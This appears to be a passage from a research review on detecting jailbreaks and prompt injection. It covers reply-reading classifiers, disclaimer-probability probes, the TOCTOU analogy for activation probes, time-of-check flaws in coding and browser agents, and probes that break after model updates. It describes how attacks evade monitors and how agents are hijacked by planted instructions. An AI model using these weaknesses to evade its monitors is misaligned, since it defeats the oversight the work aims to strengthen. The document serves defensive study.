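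### Detectors that follow the reply

Cunningham and colleagues describe a new Anthropic classifier that reads the reply together with the request and updates its verdict as the reply grows. The earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another that read replies on their own. Reading both together helped against attacks that scatter a request in pieces through a longer text. These attacks often became detectable once the model began to reassemble the pieces. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old system and two in 226,000 against the new one, or about half as many per attempt.

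These were text classifiers, so the improvement did not come from reading more layers of the protected model. Disguise also makes the model's answers less useful to the attacker. When the researchers applied two such attacks to a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

A different way to check a reply uses the model's own predictions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after giving harmful instructions. Their method interrupts the reply at a random 20% of its tokens, temporarily appends the start of a disclaimer and measures how strongly the model expects the words "illegal and unethical" to follow:

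L = −(1/n) Σ log P(word piece i | everything before it)

Here n is the number of word pieces in the phrase. A low L means the model assigns the disclaimer a high probability at that point. If L falls below a threshold, the system stops the reply and returns a refusal. The researchers used a threshold of 2 when tuning the method, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% per word piece.

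Across seven kinds of jailbreak, the method stopped harmful replies in 95.1% of cases for a Qwen model and 98.2% for a Mistral model. Without a defence, the figures were 31.0% and 12.3%, and when the model assessed its own reply, they were 80.1% and 93.6%. Checking during generation worked better than checking only at the end, and the signal was strongest right after the harmful content appeared.

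Zhao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that jailbroken models are still aware of harm, but that the pull towards a fluent continuation suppresses this awareness, which would be a form of late override. Even before further training, the Qwen model gave the disclaimer a higher probability after harmful replies than after harmless ones. But the defence runs its checks on a copy trained to increase this difference, so the success rates partly reflect that training. The method also reads only the output of the whole network, so it can't show at which layer the recognition forms or loses its influence.

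Frequent checks create more opportunities for false alarms. If each check had an independent 0.01% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless reply, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 checks would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

Scores at neighbouring tokens are similar, so the real increase is smaller, and averaging over several tokens reduces it further. A system still needs a rule for when a score is high enough to act on.

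Two examples from Jiao and Anderson show why a fixed threshold can be awkward. In the first, a user asked an agent for a note, which contained an instruction to email the user's search history to a stranger. The detector's score rose from 0.31 after the request to 0.98 after the agent searched for the note, so an alarm could have stopped the agent before it sent anything. In the second, a patient asked an agent to adjust the settings of a brain implant. The score was already 0.81 after the request, before the agent had done anything wrong.

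A threshold of 0.5 would have stopped the second agent immediately and prevented harm in this case, but similar requests also appear in transcripts that count as safe because the agent goes on to refuse. One partial remedy is to use a more lenient threshold at the start of a model's reasoning and a stricter one later, an approach Jiao and Anderson attribute to the earlier work on SIREN. They leave the choice of thresholds for agents to future work, which would need labels for individual steps and a measure of how many useful tasks the alarms interrupt.

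### Whether a detector needs the original run

A detector could run the finished text through all the layers of a second copy of the model, instead of reading the computation that produces the answer, and classify the text before the system releases the reply. This would lose any useful information that exists only in the original run.

Oldfield and colleagues tested this with monitors made from small trainable additions to a model's weights. They switched on these additions only after a conversation had ended, so the monitor could use the stored results of the whole conversation without changing them. The monitor had to predict whether a hint from the user, or an instruction planted in a tool's output, had changed the model's answer. Other monitors had the same design but received an altered conversation, which was either paraphrased, packed into a single message in its original wording,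 or given a new system prompt.

On the test with user hints, monitors of the original run had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models. Monitors given the exact wording in a different presentation reached 0.95 to 0.97, while those given paraphrases reached only 0.87 to 0.91. The original run's lead over the best alternative never exceeded 0.014, so most of the information these monitors needed could be recovered from the exact text, without the original hidden states.

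The advantage was often larger on a harder group of cases, where paraphrasing a question changed whether the hint had affected the answer. These cases are borderline for the model, and small details of the original computation may decide them. Judging whether a request is harmful might depend less on those details, but Oldfield and colleagues didn't test that task. If it does depend less on them, a developer worried about late formation could have a second copy of the model process the full exchange through every layer, though this would require the additional computation that probes are meant to avoid.

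## How far the comparison with time-of-check to time-of-use flaws holds

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw arises when something changes after a program checks it, but the program acts as if the check still held. A safety check inside a network looks similar, because software relies on a check at layer 8 to judge an answer that later layers produce. But no outsider can change anything between layer 8 and the answer, so the main remedies for TOCTOU flaws don't apply there. Actual TOCTOU flaws do occur elsewhere in AI systems, such as when agents act on outdated information or developers leave old probes in place after changing a model.

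### The file example and its remedies

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, describe the standard case on Unix. An ordinary user has a program with administrator privileges save data in a file named /tmp/X. The program first checks whether the user may write to /tmp/X and, if so, opens it and writes. The operating system looks up the name separately for each step, so if the user repoints it to the system's password file after the check, the program opens the password file instead of the file it checked. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw.

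An attacker can exploit such a flaw only if two conditions hold. The program must leave an interval between the check and the action that relies on it, which Bishop and Dilger call the programming condition. The attacker must also be able to use that interval to undo what the check established, which they call the environmental condition. If the user could not alter the directory containing /tmp/X, the interval would still exist, but an attacker could not exploit it.

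One remedy is for a program to open the file first and then check it through its file descriptor, a number the operating system ties directly to the open file. Another program can make the file's name point to a different file but cannot redirect the descriptor, so the first program uses the same file it checked. MITRE's *CWE-367*, the entry for this flaw in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists other remedies. A program can lock the file before checking it, or check again after using it. It can also run with only the user's permissions, so that the operating system refuses anything the user could not do alone. Shortening the interval between check and use makes an attack harder but does not remove the flaw. Some system calls avoid the interval by combining the check and the use in one atomic operation, which nothing can interrupt.

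### Mapping the flaw onto a network

| | File example | Check at layer 8 of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Program asks whether the user may write to /tmp/X | Probe scores the hidden state |
| Use | Program opens the file and writes | Model samples a token |
| Gap | Time between the two steps | Layers 9 to 32 |
| Event in the gap | Attacker repoints the name | Layers compute new states from existing ones |
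| Attacker's last chance to act | Just before the file opens | Before layer 1 runs |

The first three rows match well. In both cases, a system treats a verdict on one state as if it covered a later one. Liu and colleagues attribute many jailbreaks to a similar problem, a late override they call the "recognition–enforcement gap".

Late override is nevertheless a poor match for a TOCTOU flaw. In the file example, the check gives permission, which then goes out of date. In late override, the probe's flag is still correct at layer 32, and the model answers only because nothing acted on the flag. Late formation is a closer match because the probe does give permission.

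The environmental condition fails even for late formation. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the activations of a model with fixed weights are a deterministic function of its input. The attacker contributes only the text, which is complete before the first layer runs. By the time the probe reads layer 8, the prompt has already determined every hidden state up to layer 32.

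Time matters in one case and not in the other. Suppose that changes to a file arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second. The chance of at least one change during a gap of t seconds is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

If changes occur at random, once every ten seconds on average, the chance of one falling between check and use is 63% for a ten-second gap and about 1% for a gap of a tenth of a second. Running layers 9 to 32 of a network a hundred times faster would not reduce the risk in this way, because the layers would still compute the same values. The risk in a network depends on how much computation follows the check.

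Sampling adds a small complication because the model draws tokens at random, so a prompt that gets the same score every time can still produce different replies. The attacker does not control the draw but can submit the prompt repeatedly. A verdict on a prompt therefore has to cover all the replies the model might plausibly give. Checking at every token does not remove all of this uncertainty. According to *FreoStream* (2026), detectors that judge a reply as it appears wrongly block some sensitive but harmless text and miss some jailbreaks, because they cannot take later tokens into account.

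Other people can add text between forward passes, as when a user sends a second message or an agent fetches a web page that somebody else wrote. The new text doesn't change the hidden states already checked, but it can change the purpose of the earlier text. A request for a list of common cleaning products looks harmless until the next message asks which of them are dangerous to mix. The earlier verdict can then be out of date, much as in the file example, and the remedy is to check the new tokens together with the earlier ones.

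### Which remedies carry over

Locks and file descriptors keep the checked object from changing, but the state at layer 8 does not change anyway. A probe on the last layer would be the closest counterpart to an atomic operation, since only the choice of the next token comes after it.

Closing the gap between check and use completely fixes the flaw in the file example, but it may fix very little in a network. One of Wang and colleagues' last-layer probes missed almost every harmful prompt in HarmBench because it had learned the wrong features. A later check can help when harm forms late, because it gives the probe a more readable state, but a probe that relies on the wrong features can still misclassify that state.

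The remedy of checking again carries over to models, whether the second check is at higher layers or on the reply before the user sees it. So does limiting a program's powers. A developer can withhold tools that a task does not need, so that a request that gets past the probe achieves less. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of security research on coding agents, makes the same point that an attacker gains nothing from hijacking a model if the surrounding system refuses the action. Limiting tools works for agents that need them to do damage, but it is less useful against a model that writes out dangerous instructions, because the text itself is harmful.

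### Two closer comparisons

Network security offers a better match for late formation. In 1998 Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham described a weakness in intrusion detection systems, which watch traffic on its way to a computer and raise an alarm if it resembles an attack. Messages travel in pieces, and the monitor has to reassemble them the same way the receiving computer will. If two pieces overlap, the monitor and the computer may keep different versions of the overlapping part. The monitor then examines a harmless message while the computer assembles a different one from the same data.

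This comparison doesn't require a second party to act between the check and the use. The attacker acts only through the input, and the failure occurs because the monitor and the recipient interpret that input differently. A probe at layer 8 is in a similar position if later layers interpret a request differently than the probe does.

Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, found a small example of how a probe's reading of a request might diverge from the model's. A typing error rotated the hidden state at the affected token by about 50 degrees, but the model still handled the text correctly. About ten tokens later, the shift had fallen to less than 15% of its original size. A probe that read only the misspelt token might therefore give an unusual score to a request that the model handles correctly. The rotation alone does not show that this would happen, because it may leave the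 harm signal unchanged.

The comparison with intrusion detection is imperfect too. A network monitor reassembles messages with its own software and may have little information about the recipient's, whereas a probe reads the model's own intermediate computation. The remedies also require different amounts of computation. A monitor can often copy the recipient's reassembly rules, which are short. To reproduce how the later layers process a prompt, a developer would have to run those layers or a second copy of the whole model.

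The principle of complete mediation, an older rule from computer security, is more useful for deciding when to check. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975. It requires a system to check every access to every object and discourages relying on remembered results. A system that scores a prompt once and then lets the model write a thousand tokens relies on a remembered result. Under the principle, it would also check the reply, and an agent would need a new check before each action.

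Complete mediation does not help in choosing which layer to read, because one layer passing its result to the next is not an access that anyone could refuse. It also assumes that each check returns the right answer. An operating system can look up a user's permissions in a table, but a probe only estimates a probability, so checking more often also produces more false alarms.

### Where the flaw occurs literally

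The principle applies most directly to agents, which act on files, web pages and accounts that others can change. Rashidi identifies a fault common to several branches of research on coding agents: a system checks an authorization once and then trusts it indefinitely. Examples are TOCTOU flaws, permissions that outlast the subtask they were for, and tools whose descriptions an agent examines only when it first connects to them.

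Early versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the dialog that asks whether to trust it. Rashidi compares this flaw, which Anthropic has since corrected, to a TOCTOU flaw. But in the file example the check comes first and goes out of date, whereas in Claude Code the action could come before the check had finished.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first dedicated study of TOCTOU flaws in language-model agents. Lilienthal and Hong started with AgentDojo's 97 tasks and removed those built around planted instructions and those that needed only one tool call, which left 66. From each task's reference solution, they judged that 56 of these could contain the flaw, because one tool call reads something and a later call assumes that it has not changed. For instance, an agent might find a free hour in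 a shared calendar and then book it after somebody else has taken it.

Three defences were tested. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions but only 14% of those the agent planned itself. Fusing two tools into a single operation worked much better at shortening the gap between check and use, because the agent no longer stopped to reason between the calls.

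With all three defences, the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of executed runs with a flaw fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, the second drop is from about eight runs to about five, so chance could explain much of it. The shorter gap is the stronger result, and it also shows how a network's layers differ, since saving the same 1.69 seconds there would not change any verdict.

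Browser agents have a longer gap because they look at a page, spend several seconds deciding what to do, and then click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed and five real websites. While the agents were deciding, the layout of some pages changed so that an advertisement or pop-up covered the intended button. On other pages, a price or the number of items in stock changed, or a login code expired.

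All ten agents failed when prices, stock or codes changed, but three resisted every change of layout. Those three select a page element by its identity, while the others generally click at a position on the screen. Selecting by identity works like a file descriptor, because the click either reaches the intended button or fails, instead of landing on whatever has taken its place. But it gives no protection if the button stays the same and the price next to it rises. Bishop and Dilger drew the same distinction for files, where an attacker may point the name at a different file or alter the original file's contents.

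Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor that records changes to the page while the agent is planning and cancels the action if it finds any. On one agent framework, the share of cases in which the flaw occurred at least once in ten runs fell from 100% to zero. Warning the agent about page changes in its instructions made no measurable difference. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the final check and the click, because browsers have no way to freeze a page while an outside program acts. The monitor may also interrupt an agent unnecessarily, since many pages constantly refresh their advertisements.

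A change after the check does not always make an action unsafe. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give the example of an agent about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. An audit might update the snapshot's version number but leave it eligible, while a failed validation would update the number and make promotion unsafe. A rule that stops the agent whenever the version changes would stop it in both cases. Such a rule would be useless inside a network, where hidden states change at every layer of every request, so a second check there has to assess what the new state means.

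Rechecking also fails if it omits a relevant fact. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes an agent that read a file and asked for approval to write to it. Before the approval came, a second session saved a newer version. The software then rechecked who was acting, which file was involved and whether the permission was valid, but not which version the agent had read, so the agent overwrote the newer one. This was a single constructed run, so it shows that the failure can occur but not how often.

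The approval itself can also lapse. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that two widely used agent frameworks carried out approved actions without checking whether the approval was still valid. It proposes requiring a valid authorization when the action takes effect. In one of these frameworks, this requirement blocked 28 writes that the unmodified software had carried out without authority.

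### Approvals that expire without an attacker

A slow safety check can create a TOCTOU problem by itself. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied automated control systems in which a language model must approve each action. The system keeps running while the model decides, so a correct approval may no longer be valid when it arrives. They proposed estimating how long each approval will last:

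lifetime in steps = distance from the safety limit / recent average change per step

Suppose a sensor network must keep packet loss at or below 0.10. Loss is now 0.06 and has been changing by about 0.01 per step, so an approval has an estimated lifetime of 0.04/0.01 = 4 steps. If the model takes two seconds to return an approval and the system takes a step every quarter of a second, the approval will be eight steps old when it arrives. The system should reject it and use a safe fallback.

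In five simulated systems, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals expired within eight steps. With the lifetime rule, this fell to between 0% and 1.8%. The approvals came from an exact checker instead of a language model, so Shraga and colleagues could separate expiry from mistaken judgement. A rule that rejects many approvals would also lower the expiry rate, so the reduction alone does not show that the rule rejected the right ones.

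A probe's result has no equivalent lifetime within a forward pass. A high or low score at layer 8 doesn't indicate how many more layers it will remain reliable for, and nothing in the environment drifts in the meantime. The delay matters only if the environment changes before the model's answer takes effect.

### Probes that outlive the model they were trained on

A probe can also go out of date if a developer trains and tests it on one version of a model and keeps using it after the model's weights change. This is much closer to a TOCTOU flaw than anything that happens between layers. The developer's test is the check, running the probe in deployment is the use, and someone changes the model in between, usually the developer but possibly a customer who fine-tunes it.

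In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how much this matters in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Duan trained linear probes at six layers to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, private information, and unsafe requests among similar harmless ones, then updated the models in twelve ways and applied the original probes unchanged. Some updates only quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with adapters, which are small sets of additional weights.

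| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes losing 0.05 or more (%) | Probes ending below 0.70 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8 to 3.3 | 0 |
| Adapter kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3 | 13.8 |
| Adapter merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2 | 13.8 |
| Adapter trained on a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8 | 13.8 |

Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large losses in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful prompts. Harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024 AUROC over all the updates, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

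In a sample of 42 cases, newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there. This agrees with Llorente-Saguer's results for Gemma-3. In both studies, the original probe failed at the same layer where it had once worked, and a new probe at that layer could succeed, so neither result involves late formation.

Duan also found a repair that needs no labelled examples. It runs the old and new models on the same prompts and fits a matrix A that maps the new hidden states onto the old ones. The old probe then takes A·h as input instead of h. This repaired all 111 outdated probes in the test, but the standard was lenient: a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or scored above 0.70. The repaired harmfulness probes did about as well as the originals. The study covered only two fairly small models, and the repair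 requires the developer to keep a copy of the old model.

The remedies for the file example do have counterparts here. A developer can release the model and its probe together, and prevent the software from starting if the weights differ from those used to test the probe. This works like a file descriptor because it ties the test to specific weights instead of a model's name. If the weights must change, the developer can retest the probe before using it again.

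A threshold can go out of date even if the weights stay the same. Gao set thresholds for a probe on AgentDojo using one set of cases and applied them to others. Each case consisted of ten attempts by the agent and counted as a false alarm if any harmless attempt was flagged. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases produced them in 18.7% to 20.0%. At its 5% threshold, one monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Keeping the same model version would not have prevented this, because the cases changed. A developer would need to keep testing the threshold on recent traffic.
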